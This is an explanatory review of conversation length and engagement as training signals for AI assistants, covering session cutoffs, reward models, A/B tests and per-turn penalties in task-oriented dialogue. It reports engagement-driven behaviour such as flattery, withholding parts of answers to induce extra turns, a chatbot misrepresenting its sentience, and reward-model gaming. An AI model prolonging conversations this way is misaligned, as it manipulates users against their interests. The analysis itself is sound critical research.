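# Conversation length and engagement as training signals for AI assistants

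## What is measured, and how it enters training

Conversation length and engagement measure how much people use an AI assistant, including how many messages they exchange with it in one sitting, how many minutes they spend, and how often they come back. Companies routinely collect these figures, and some have used them to train models or to decide which version of a model to release. However, people can use an assistant a lot without getting much from it.

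A turn is one user message together with the assistant's reply. Each turn adds one to a conversation's turn count, whether the task needed it, it repaired a mistake, the user freely chose it, or the assistant induced it. For example, someone reading about plate tectonics might ask why the Himalayas are still rising, follow up on the answer, and move on to volcanoes, stopping after fifteen turns. Someone else might ask for a spreadsheet formula and keep reporting that it fails on blank cells until the fifteenth attempt works. A log that counts turns records fifteen for both conversations.

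### Turns, sessions, minutes, days

The turn is the most clearly defined of the units. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, call it a chat round. Each round consists of a user message and everything the assistant sends before the next one, including files. Conversation length is the number of turns in a session, and a session is one continuous conversation that ends when the user leaves. Users seldom announce that they are leaving, so an analyst has to decide how long a silence must last before the session counts as over.

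A session is usually counted as over after thirty minutes of inactivity. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) traces this cutoff to a 1995 study of web browsing. The mean gap between a user's actions in that study was 9.3 minutes. The researchers added 1.5 standard deviations to get 25.5 minutes, which others later rounded up to thirty. The cutoff wasn't derived from chatbot use, but it affects how long chatbot sessions appear to be. If a person sends ten messages, leaves for forty minutes and then sends five more, a one-hour cutoff gives one session of fifteen turns, while a thirty-minute cutoff gives two sessions averaging 7.5 turns.

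The number of sessions also depends on the cut-off in real logs, which are larger in scale. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) reconstructs ChatGPT use from the browsing records of American households. The records contain 449,391 sessions with a fifteen-minute cut-off, 409,133 with one hour, and 391,282 with two hours. They contain only 263,008 distinct conversations (counted within each household and month), because people reopen old threads. Anyone measuring conversation length must therefore also decide whether returning to yesterday's thread continues a conversation or starts a new one. The study also counts two threads open side by side as two sessions. On the platform that Li and colleagues studied, each user had a single unending thread, which could be divided only by time.

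Researchers disagree about whether a right cut-off exists. Meiss, Duncan and colleagues (2010), in *What's in a Session*, recorded the web traffic of about a thousand students in a dormitory and tried a range of cut-offs. The number, duration and size of sessions all changed smoothly with the cut-off, without levelling off, and they called the choice "purely arbitrary". Halfaker and colleagues plotted the gaps between actions on a logarithmic scale and saw two humps in most of their datasets, typically one near a minute and one near a day. They set the cut-off where a gap is equally likely to belong to either hump. This gave 14 minutes between online games and 335 minutes between questions on a programming forum, and they recommend an hour as a rule of thumb. Part of the disagreement may come from the data, since Halfaker and colleagues looked at one kind of action at a time, while Meiss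 and colleagues pooled every page request.

Average conversation lengths from two assistants are comparable only if both use the same cut-off. A comparison within one experiment is more reliable because the same arbitrary rule applies to both groups. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 9,586 new users to a warm or neutral persona, and the warm persona raised the number of sessions by 8.1% with a thirty-minute cut-off. They report that their main results also hold with cut-offs of sixty and ninety minutes.

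Mean conversation length is also hard to estimate, because a few very long conversations can dominate it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) studied Chai, an app for chatting with invented characters, and defined the mean as total turns divided by number of sessions. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations ran to ten messages or fewer, while 0.1% ran past 5,000. The tail roughly followed a power law with a slope of −1.8. Such a distribution has no finite mean, so the sample average does not converge as more conversations are added. The paper therefore averaged only conversations of at most 100 messages. This is reasonable, but a conversation that grows from 95 messages to 105 is then excluded, which lowers the average. The distribution also had a spike at 70 messages, the daily limit for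 users who did not pay.

Silence also makes time spent hard to measure, because a user who sends nothing may be reading or may have walked away. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) count the gap between two messages in full if it is under a minute and as 15 seconds otherwise, so a user who reads for 65 seconds adds less time than one who reads for 55. They acknowledge that the rule can undercount typed conversations, where people take time to compose. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) uses minutes instead of message counts because people speak and type at different speeds. It reports 4.35 minutes a day for text and 5.56 for a neutral voice. If it used a similar timing rule, the rule could account for some of that difference. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement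 with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, caps every session at 120 minutes in case someone left the app open.

The remaining measures track whether users return. In the Ash study, active days are the calendar days on which a user started at least one session, so the count ranges from 0 to 28 over four weeks. Retention is the share of users who are active again a stated number of days after first use. Measuring day-thirty retention takes thirty days, and the users must stay with the same chatbot throughout. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on the social chatbots that Meta runs inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, uses two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days (or other periods) on which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at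 all. A change that drives away light users will raise depth even if the remaining users behave the same as before.

Engagement is a family of measurements of use, and it doesn't show whether the use did anyone good. A well-meaning developer wants to know how much the user benefited, but no log contains this, so engagement serves as a proxy, a quantity that stands in for one nobody can measure. A proxy's sign is positive if more of it is evidence of more benefit, and negative if more of it is evidence of less. The sign can differ between measures. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked", but treats daily, weekly or monthly return as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. The sign can also differ within one measure, since a fifteenth turn is evidence of more benefit in the geology conversation and of less in the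 spreadsheet one.

### How an assistant learns from feedback

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on feedback, which can include measures of engagement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines that last stage, reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes several replies, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. The reward usually adds up several signals (correctness, safety, whether users like the answer). According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their weights shapes the resulting behaviour.

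People cannot score every reply by hand, so developers train a second model to do it. Annotators compare pairs of replies, and this reward model learns to give each reply a score *r* such that the difference in scores predicts the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point above B, the formula predicts that annotators will prefer A about 73% of the time. If A scores two points above B, the prediction rises to about 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score replies that no person has read. It can also learn from labels other than comparisons, such as whether a user pressed thumbs-up.

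Developers can use an engagement score with less training compute than reinforcement learning requires. Irvine and colleagues had their chatbot draft four replies to each message and sent the user the one that scored highest, a method called best-of-N. This left the chatbot's parameters unchanged. Nie and colleagues also sample several replies and pick the one that scores highest, but they keep it as a training example if its score exceeds a threshold, so that the model learns to write such replies without the selection step.

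Before release, developers run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares their behavior. Meta typically gives each version 10% of traffic and measures the results over a week. OpenAI runs small tests and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and what it calls usage patterns.

### Three points of entry

Engagement can enter this process as a term in the reward. In the simplest form, the reward for a reply is *Q* + λ*E*, where *Q* is a score for quality, *E* is a prediction or measurement of continued use, and λ is the weight on *E*. If λ is above zero, replies that keep the user chatting earn a higher reward, and every training update favors them. Nie and colleagues built a model that could supply *E* by predicting whether the user will write again within ten minutes. They kept it out of reinforcement learning because they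 judged it too easy to game, and instead used it to help rank the candidate replies that became training examples. The prediction therefore still influenced the chatbot, but less strongly. Their training also scored one reply at a time, with the conversation up to that point fixed. Rewarding the length of an entire conversation would require live users or a program that simulates them.

Engagement can also enter training earlier, as the label from which a reward model learns what a good reply is. Irvine and colleagues counted a reply as good if the user sent another message after it, which yields labels from every conversation without anyone having to rate replies. In both conversations above, this method labels the first fourteen replies good and the last one bad. The last reply in the geology conversation was just the one before the user stopped for dinner. In the spreadsheet conversation,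 the fourteen replies labeled good were formulas that failed, and the one labeled bad was the formula that worked. A reward model trained on millions of conversations will average over many such cases, and it may still learn something useful if most people who keep writing do so because they like the replies. But the label doesn't distinguish these cases, and the developer may never notice, because the reward model's output looks like any other quality score.

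The release decision is the last point at which engagement can enter, even if it appears nowhere in training. Developers make several versions, test them on users, and release the one with the best engagement metrics. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that test users were more likely to return to daily, although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had said that it felt off. Selecting a version shapes the model less precisely than a reward does, because choosing one version out of eight conveys at most three bits of information, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the model reply by reply. But an A/B test can detect effects that no label on a single reply can capture, such as users forming a habit of returning over a week, and these effects can accumulate if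 a company selects this way with every update.

Whichever way a proxy enters training, optimising it can break the correlation that made it useful, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Among ordinary replies, longer conversations may well go with more helpful answers, but flattery, vagueness and half-finished answers also lengthen conversations. Training favours whatever raises the measure most easily, regardless of the cause, and once the easy gains in helpfulness run out, that will often be something else. The model then produces replies unlike those on which the correlation was observed, so the earlier evidence no longer applies to them. Meta had a similar problem when it trained its chatbot for engagement, using a reward model as the proxy. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%,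 but in the A/B test engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

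## Why the same length can mean success or failure

A longer conversation can be good or bad for the user, depending on which kind of turn made it longer. A turn count combines four kinds. Needed turns are those the task requires, such as giving an airline a booking number. In repair turns, the user corrects the assistant. Chosen turns are ones the user freely takes, such as asking about volcanoes after a question about the Himalayas. Induced turns happen because the assistant pressures the user or withholds something, as when it lists two of three tips and asks whether the user would like the third. An extra chosen turn usually leaves the user better off, while an extra repair turn takes effort that a better answer would have saved.

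Ordinary chat logs contain many new requests and much repair. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies user messages in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. About 27% of the messages open a conversation, 40% make a new request, 31% try an earlier request again, and 1% are praise. New requests make up 55% of the messages after the opening one. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) puts that share at 36.4%, so the proportions depend heavily on the sample and on how researchers define the categories. Another third of the messages in that study are follow-ups without concrete feedback, such as "Reflect on your response", which is probably repair, and "And does George like it too?", which is probably curiosity.

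Longer coding conversations seem to contain more repair. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), bug fixing makes up 11.5% to 15.1% of the tasks in conversations of two to four turns, and 71.4% in conversations of fourteen. Satisfaction also falls as conversations get longer, but a language model assigned the scores, and the method treats complaints in the user's next message as a sign of dissatisfaction, so the two findings are not independent. Some of the bugs may also have been in code the user brought, in which case the turns spent fixing them were necessary.

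In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported a failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-ups and 12.0% of those without. A follow-up is therefore a warning sign, but 70% of conversations with follow-ups had no reported failure. One participant sent sixteen follow-ups and found about 10% of the content inaccurate, but rated the conversation 4 out of 5. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports a larger gap for AI agents that run tools, with users explicitly pointing out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions, 19.4 times the single-turn rate. Part of this gap exists because a user who sends only one message has no later message in which to complain.

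### Four hard cases

A student asks a tutoring assistant for the derivative of x² sin x, and the assistant deliberately withholds the answer and asks which rule applies. The extra turn is needed because the student wants to learn calculus, and working out the rule is part of that. If an engineer who wants the derivative for a report gets the same reply, the extra turn is induced, even though the text of the conversation may be identical up to that point. The difference is the user's goal, so a reasonable test is whether the user would accept the withholding if they knew the reason for it.

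A refund request can contain three of the four kinds within a few minutes. The customer gives an order number (needed), explains again that the parcel arrived broken, not late (repair), and declines store credit twice before the refund goes through (induced). The company may count some of the extra turns as successes. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) studies customer-service chatbots that ask users for information the business wants. Its "task success rate" is the share of sessions in which the chatbot obtains that information. A separate measure tracks whether the chatbot responds to the customer's questions, but it also counts responses that are factually wrong.

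Someone who confides in a chatbot about a breakup at one in the morning may send forty messages and want to send every one. These look like chosen turns and may help, but the person may also lose a night's sleep, and the assistant may have helped create the wish to continue. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation runs more than twice as long on average as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresents its sentience, the remainder is over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who are already attached may both write such messages and stay longer. Separating chosen from induced turns requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as the sleep quality and relationship satisfaction that *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with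 a purpose-built conversational AI* measured at week four.

The last case is a conversation with a single turn. One user asks how long to boil an egg, gets a one-line answer and leaves. Another gets a useless one-line answer, gives up and leaves. Sorting turns by kind can't separate these conversations, because they differ in why the user left. Some users also start a conversation by accident. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) used logs from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams built chatbots for casual conversation with Alexa users. In dialogues of fewer than three turns, the user had often launched the chatbot accidentally. The researchers excluded these dialogues and the longest 5%, some of which consisted of users repeating themselves over and over.

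### What the correlation measures

A little algebra shows how the mix of turns determines the sign of the signal. Let X₁ to X₄ be the numbers of needed, repair, chosen and induced turns in a conversation, so that length L is their sum. Suppose that one more turn of kind i changes the user's benefit B by a(i), and that everything else affecting benefit is unrelated to length. If the four numbers vary independently of each other, then

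Cov(B, L) = a(1)·Var(X₁) + a(2)·Var(X₂) + a(3)·Var(X₃) + a(4)·Var(X₄)

The covariance is positive if longer conversations tend to be more beneficial and negative if they tend to be less beneficial. The formula follows from multiplying out the covariance of the two sums. Every pair of different kinds contributes zero because the kinds are independent, and each kind paired with itself leaves its variance.

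In an invented example, a chosen turn adds 1 to benefit and a repair turn subtracts 1 on both a companion app and a help desk, and the numbers of other kinds of turn don't vary. On the app, the number of chosen turns has a variance of 16 and the number of repair turns has a variance of 4, so the covariance between length and benefit is 16 − 4 = +12. On the help desk, the variances are 1 and 9, so the covariance is 1 − 9 = −8. Longer conversations therefore tend to be more beneficial on the app and less beneficial on the help desk, even though each kind of turn has the same effect in both.

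Only the variances appear in the formula, so turns that occur equally often in every conversation don't affect the covariance. If each refund takes exactly four needed turns, those turns contribute nothing, even if they make up most of the log. The sign of the covariance can also change as a product improves. Suppose the help desk fixes its most common misunderstandings and the variance of repair turns drops from 9 to 0.5. The covariance is then +0.5, and a dashboard that treats short conversations as successes is now wrong.

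The assumption of independence is unrealistic, since someone who enjoys a conversation will probably put up with more repair. Each correlation between two kinds adds (a(i) + a(j)) times their covariance to the total. This term is zero in the invented examples, because +1 and −1 cancel, but in general it could raise or lower the total.

### Why a positive correlation doesn't justify lengthening conversations

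Suppose the companion app's developers find the covariance of +12 in their logs. The variance of length is 16 + 4 = 20, so regressing benefit on length gives a slope of 12/20, or 0.6 units of benefit per extra turn. They conclude that three more turns per conversation would add 1.8 units of benefit, and they train the model to prolong conversations.

The prediction holds only if the added turns have the same mix of kinds as the turns that made some past conversations longer than others. The change in benefit is the sum of a(i) times the change in the number of turns of kind i, and Goodhart's law suggests that training will raise whichever kind is easiest to add. Induced turns are easier to add than chosen ones, because the model only has to hold something back or end each reply with a question, while getting more chosen turns requires it to become more interesting. If the model adds three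 induced turns to every conversation, and each lowers benefit by 0.5 (another invented number), length rises by three turns as planned and benefit falls by 1.5.

The developers may not see the problem in the new version's logs either. If every conversation gains the same three induced turns, the variance of induced turns is still zero, and the covariance is still +12. Longer conversations in the new logs are still better than shorter ones, but all of them are worse than before. The developers would notice only if they measured benefit directly and compared the two versions. Penalizing turns carries the same risk in reverse, since the easiest turns to remove may be needed ones.

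### Length and ratings in the Alexa Prize

The Alexa Prize offers unusually good data on this question because Amazon asked users at the end of each conversation to rate, from 1 to 5, how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri et al., 2018) reports a correlation of 0.81 between a chatbot's median conversation duration and its user ratings. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.575 between average conversation length and ratings across fifteen chatbots. Ratings correlated more strongly with the average length of a stretch on one topic, which suggests that what the extra turns are about matters.

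Within a single chatbot, there is almost no relationship between length and rating. Shalyminov and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 across individual conversations with their own entry, Alana. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), which reviews the work of several teams, likewise describes the correlation as positive but relatively weak.

These results are compatible. A chatbot that understands speech well will get longer conversations and higher ratings than one that doesn't, and averaging over thousands of users removes most of the noise. Two conversations with the same chatbot differ mainly in the user, the topic and luck. So the 0.81 figure is decent evidence that length can rank chatbots that nobody has trained to prolong conversations, but weak evidence that the longer of two conversations with one chatbot was the better one.

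Venkatesh and colleagues knew that misunderstandings could add turns, but judged the effect negligible after reading a random sample. There is some reason to doubt this. In Alana's logs, conversation length correlated at 0.67 with the number of turns containing positive feedback, but also at 0.49 with the number containing negative feedback. Longer conversations have more room for both, so we can't infer much about quality from either correlation.

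In *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020) found that ratings of Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's entry in the 2019 competition, rose with the number of turns and then dropped off. They contrast this with the earlier finding across all chatbots, and suggest that Chirpy Cardinal had limited content, so users became dissatisfied once the novelty wore off. If so, the value of a chosen turn shrinks as the conversation goes on and may turn negative, whereas the covariance formula assumes it is constant. Accumulating repair turns could produce the same curve. In either case, a single correlation coefficient would not show the turning point.

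The rating is an imperfect measure of benefit because it measures whether people want to talk to the chatbot again, which is close to measuring future engagement. People also rated fewer than half of the conversations in the 2017 competition.

Shalyminov and colleagues also found evidence in favor of length as a training signal. They trained a model to rank candidate replies, using replies from long conversations as good examples and replies from short ones as bad examples. When the model had to choose between a reply that a user had praised (with a remark like "that's pretty cool") and a random one, it picked the praised reply 82.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a model trained on ratings. With more data, which is easy to get because every conversation has a length, it reached 87%. So length carries information about which replies people like. But a praised reply is easy to tell from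 a random one, and the test used recorded conversations, so it couldn't show what a chatbot would do to users once developers optimized it for length.

### When people would have stopped

The length of a conversation often doesn't match how long people wanted to talk. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and colleagues tested this for human conversations in a study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2021. They surveyed 806 people about their most recent conversation and had 126 pairs of strangers talk in a laboratory for one to 45 minutes, for a total of 932 conversations. According to Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021), only about 2% ended when both people wanted, and 30% when at least one did. In 46%, both wanted to stop sooner, and in 10% both wanted to go on.

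On average, the strangers wanted to talk almost a minute longer than they did. That difference is small because people who wanted more cancelled out people who wanted less. Mastroianni's own account, Experimental History's *Do conversations end when people want them to?*, puts the typical gap between desired and actual length at seven minutes in one direction or the other. The laboratory figures exclude another 57 pairs who were still talking when the researchers stopped them at 45 minutes, but including them doesn't change the results.

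Two of the causes should matter less with a chatbot. The strangers wanted to stop at different times and guessed badly when their partner wanted to stop, whereas a chatbot's user has only their own wishes to consider and can close the app without being rude. But Mastroianni also compares a conversation to a highway with exits far apart, because people don't like to leave in the middle of something. An assistant that ends every reply with a question may give users fewer natural points to stop.

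People who want to stop talking may also still have something to gain from continuing. The British Psychological Society's *Conversations with strangers remain enjoyable for much longer than we expect* describes five studies with more than 1,000 participants, who consistently underestimated how much they would enjoy talking further. In Scientific American's *People Literally Don’t Know When to Shut Up—or Keep Talking—Science Confirms*, the behavioral scientist Nicholas Epley proposes an experiment in which some conversations end when a participant first wants to stop and others continue past that point. A chatbot developer could cheaply run a version of this experiment by randomizing whether the assistant invites the user to continue, then asking the user some days later whether the conversation had been worth the time.

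### A before-and-after comparison

Developers more often compare usage before and after an upgrade. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) describes a chatbot developed at Alibaba that answers questions about players, statistics and games for users in mainland China. The paper compares usage of the old version over thirty days in July 2026 with usage of the upgraded version over thirty days in October.

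| Measure | October, with July set to 1 |
|---|---|
| Questions per user | 1.36 |
| Share of users with three or more sessions | 2.26 |
| Share of users active on three or more days | 2.27 |
| Share of users who return exactly seven days after first observed use | 2.39 |
| Share of sessions with three or more turns | 1.50 |

Chen and colleagues read these figures as a sign of deeper conversations and stronger engagement. They also caution that the two periods fall in different phases of the sporting calendar, so the upgrade can't explain all of the change. It's unclear whether it explains most of it. In July, during the offseason, 32.1% of questions concerned trades and other player moves. As the regular season began, questions about predictions, schedules and game analysis rose from 8.0% to 20.4% of the total. Someone who checks a trade rumor may have no reason to return a week later, but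 during the season there are always new games to ask about, so retention might have doubled even without the upgrade.

The users had probably changed as well. The chatbot went live in June, so many people in July were trying it for the first time, and by October those who disliked it had left. The retention figure may exaggerate this difference because it starts from a user's first observed active day. The analysis used no persistent identifiers, so someone who had used the chatbot since June may have counted as new on their first visit in October. Chen and colleagues withhold the absolute values, so a ratio of 2.39 could mean a rise from 2% to 4.8% or from 20% to 48%.

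A test in which both versions answered the same 500 questions provides better evidence that the upgrade improved quality. The score for factual correctness, which a language model assigned, rose from 75.8 to 86.3, and the average wait fell from 26.4 to 15.5 seconds. But the test doesn't establish why more sessions had three or more turns. More accurate answers should reduce repair, while faster ones make it easier to ask another question out of interest. The average answer also grew from 240.8 to 621.5 characters, which might prompt new questions or bury the statistic that the user wanted.

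An A/B test in October would have separated the upgrade's effect on usage from the effects of the season and the product's age. To find out whether the extra usage helped users, the developers would still have to read a sample of the longer sessions from both groups and count how many follow-ups were meant to correct a wrong answer.

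## Fewer turns as better: task-oriented dialogue

In the 1990s, researchers who built telephone systems for train times, e-mail and travel bookings treated each additional turn as a drawback. In this kind of conversation, called task-oriented dialogue, the caller has a goal before dialing and wants to reach it quickly. Callers rarely add turns for pleasure, and the speech recognizers of the time often misheard them, so much of the variation in length probably came from repair turns, which correct misunderstandings. That would make longer calls worse on average.

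Still, the shorter call wasn't always better. In 1995 Danieli and Gerbino compared two agents that gave Italian train times to callers. When one agent misrecognized Torino as Trento, it asked a yes-or-no question to confirm the city. The other, having misrecognized Torino as Merano, asked what time the caller wanted to leave from Merano and relied on the caller to object. The first agent completed more transactions with fewer repairs, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the comparison couldn't show whether the better results outweighed the extra length. *PARADISE* (1997), by Walker, Litman and colleagues, proposed using users' satisfaction ratings to settle such questions.

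### How PARADISE scores a conversation

PARADISE combines success and costs into a single number. To measure success, researchers list the information that must change hands in a call, such as the two cities, the time of day and the departure time. Each test caller gets a scenario with known correct values, and P(A) is the share of values that come out right. Some would come out right by luck, especially when there are few options, so the formula corrects for P(E), the agreement expected by chance:

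κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

A κ (kappa) of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means every value was right. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with made-up data for 100 calls to each train agent, where chance agreement is 7.9%. The agent that confirms explicitly gets 79.5% of the values right, for a κ of 0.777. The other gets 59% right, for a κ of 0.555.

Costs can be anything the designers want less of, including turns, seconds, delays and repairs. Two sample calls both end with the 8 p.m. train. The explicit agent's call takes 23 utterances, ten of which are repair. The other agent's call takes ten utterances, and only half of one counts as repair because the caller corrects the city and gives the time of day in the same sentence.

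Seconds, utterances and κ are on different scales, so PARADISE converts each to a z-score, N(x), by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With a mean of 38.6 utterances and a standard deviation of 18.9, the 23-utterance call scores −0.83. The performance of a conversation is then

Performance = α·N(κ) − w₁·N(c₁) − w₂·N(c₂) − …

where the c's are the costs. The weights α and w come from a regression. Callers rate their satisfaction after each call, and the regression finds the weights that best predict the ratings. The designers therefore don't have to decide how many turns a success is worth. Once they have the weights, they can also score new calls without asking anyone for a rating.

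In the illustration, which uses invented ratings from sixteen users, κ gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs get 0.78. The number of utterances drops out of the equation, partly because its correlation with repairs is 0.91. The explicit agent has the lower average performance despite its higher κ. The example shows how length can lose its weight once repairs are a separate variable, but it isn't evidence about real agents. The invented data even give the explicit agent more repairs, the reverse of what Danieli and Gerbino found.

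A turn count that drops out of the equation may still matter to users. Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), warn that when two predictors correlate above 0.7, small errors in the data can change their weights a lot, so analysts should remove one before fitting. If analysts remove the turn count and keep repairs, the equation can't show whether users mind turns that aren't repairs.

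### What the fitted weights showed

*DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) applied the method to 1,904 calls to travel-planning systems from companies and universities. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded the program. Callers booked flights, and sometimes cars and hotels, then filled in a satisfaction survey.

| Predictor of satisfaction | Weight in 2000 | Weight in 2001 |
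|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Task duration | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Length of the system's turns | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Speech recognition | 0.21 (accuracy) | −0.17 (errors) |
| Caller and system talking over each other | not in the model | −0.15 |
| Words per user turn | not in the model | 0.04 |
| Variance in satisfaction explained | 38% | 27% |

The systems logged the number of turns, but neither model includes it. Time is included, and callers were less satisfied after longer calls. They were more satisfied when the system's turns were longer. In a call of fixed duration, longer system turns usually mean fewer turns, so the weight on system turn length may partly reflect a preference for fewer turns. It may also reflect that systems speak longest when they have flights to read out.

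The weight of task completion relative to duration changed between 2000 and 2001. In 2000, a one-standard-deviation rise in task completion increased predicted satisfaction about as much as a 2.9-standard-deviation fall in duration. In 2001, it was equivalent to a fall of only 0.7 standard deviations. The trips in 2001 were more varied and often more complex, and calls about complex trips took longer and left callers less satisfied. Some of the apparent effect of duration may therefore come from the complexity of the trip, in which case a faster system would raise satisfaction less than the equation predicts.

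In Hajdinjak and Mihelič's own experiments, the number of turns mattered even less. They tested a telephone weather service with 76 users and then with 68, and a hidden person listened in place of speech recognition software so that recognition errors couldn't dominate the ratings. They measured the average number of moves a user needed per request, but this measure appears in none of their final equations. In the first experiment, the strongest predictor of dissatisfaction was how often the system reported that it had no data (−0.69). In the second, the share of system moves spent checking something already said (−0.30) had a larger negative weight than elapsed time (−0.23). The two equations for satisfaction have no predictor in common.

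Such weights may not carry over to other systems either. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests in which a PARADISE model fitted on one system was applied to another. The predictions were much better for some systems than for others. For ordinary software, *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) reports that a meta-analysis by Hornbæk and Law found an average correlation of only about 0.2 among efficiency, effectiveness and satisfaction, so a developer who measures only how quickly people finish learns little about whether they succeeded or were pleased.

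### Twenty points for success, minus one per turn

A function that scores conversations can also serve as a reward. Walker (2000) did this in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* with ELVIS, a system that read people their e-mail over the phone. In 219 training calls with 73 people, ELVIS chose at random among several strategies, such as telling callers what they could say or letting them take the lead. Walker fitted a PARADISE function to these calls and used it as the reward. In 18 further calls with six new users, the learned strategy did significantly better than the random one, though that is an easy baseline to beat. Walker argued that satisfaction, task completion and the user's effort would each have been an inadequate reward alone.

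Many later researchers skipped the regression and set the weights by hand. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, used a common version for simulated users looking for restaurants and laptops:

Reward = 20 × success − number of turns

Here success is 1 or 0, and a conversation can last at most 25 turns. A success in 12 turns earns 8, and a failure after 4 turns earns −4. (The benchmark also discounts later rewards by 1% per turn, which the calculations below ignore.)

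Under this reward, a clarifying question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success enough to offset the extra turn. If a question adds one turn and raises the chance of success by d, the expected reward rises by 20d and falls by 1, so d must be above 1/20, or 5 percentage points. The threshold is lower if the question also prevents repair later. For example, a question that saves 0.6 later turns on average adds a net 0.4 turns, so d only needs to be above 2 percentage points.

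The threshold depends entirely on the chosen rewards and penalties. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) gives the example of 30 points for success, −10 for failure and −1 per turn "to encourage pithy exchanges". Success is then worth 40 points more than failure, so a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. Designers can set these values without asking users whether a threshold of 2.5 or 5 points is closer to what they want.

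The per-turn penalty became a convention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) describes a turn penalty plus a success reward as the usual design, and gives the underlying assumption as "shorter dialogue is better". *An Asynchronous Updating Reinforcement Learning Framework for Task-oriented Dialog System* (2023) still applies a small per-turn penalty to the system, though not to the simulated user. Some training methods for current assistants, such as CollabLLM, instead penalize the amount of text.

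Developers can also leave length out of the reward. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) compares a reward based only on the conversation's success with a more elaborate one that encouraged requests for information and penalized repetition. The simple reward gave the best results. Neither included a fixed penalty per turn, so the experiment shows that a system can learn without one, but not that such a penalty does harm.

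### Where the cost view fails

A penalty per turn can make giving up the choice with the higher reward. Suppose success earns 20 points, each turn loses 1, and a booking needs n more turns and has a probability p of succeeding. Continuing has an expected reward of 20p − n, and ending the conversation now has a reward of 0, so the system maximizes its reward by continuing only if p is above n/20. With ten turns to go, it should end the conversation if the chance of success is below 50%, but someone whose flight has just been canceled would probably accept ten more turns for a 40% chance of a seat.

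A booking completed on turn 22 earns −2, which is less than the −1 a system earns for failing on the first turn. Systems in Casanueva and colleagues' benchmark can say goodbye, so one could in principle learn to end the conversation immediately. *WeaSuL* (2021) warns that a constant penalty may end conversations prematurely, and proposes scoring each reply for coherence and relevance instead. With the 30-point version of the reward, the chance of success needed to justify ten more turns falls from 50% to 25%, which allows longer conversations but is still arbitrary.

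The same arithmetic can make the system skip confirmation and guess. If it is 96% sure which Friday a caller means, asking can gain at most 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 points and loses 1 for the extra turn, so guessing scores higher. That's fine when the caller wants to know a restaurant's opening hours. If the system is about to buy a nonrefundable ticket, a wrong guess is much worse than an unfinished call, but both get the same zero for success. If a wrong purchase does 60 points of damage, asking is worth 0.04 × (20 + 60) = 3.2 points, well above the 1-point penalty for a turn.

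In the sample train calls, the agent that confirms explicitly takes eight turns and the other takes three, so they earn 12 and 17 points for finding the same train. Explicit confirmation would have to raise the chance of success by 25 percentage points to make up for the five extra turns, though a designer who cared about accuracy might accept those turns for a gain of ten percentage points.

However, penalizing questions does protect users from a nuisance. Walker notes that making people confirm every utterance lowers satisfaction without necessarily completing more tasks. The weather service gives some support for this, since users disliked the confirmations even though a person was listening and there were few errors to catch. The useful number of confirmations depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, and a fixed penalty per turn accounts for neither.

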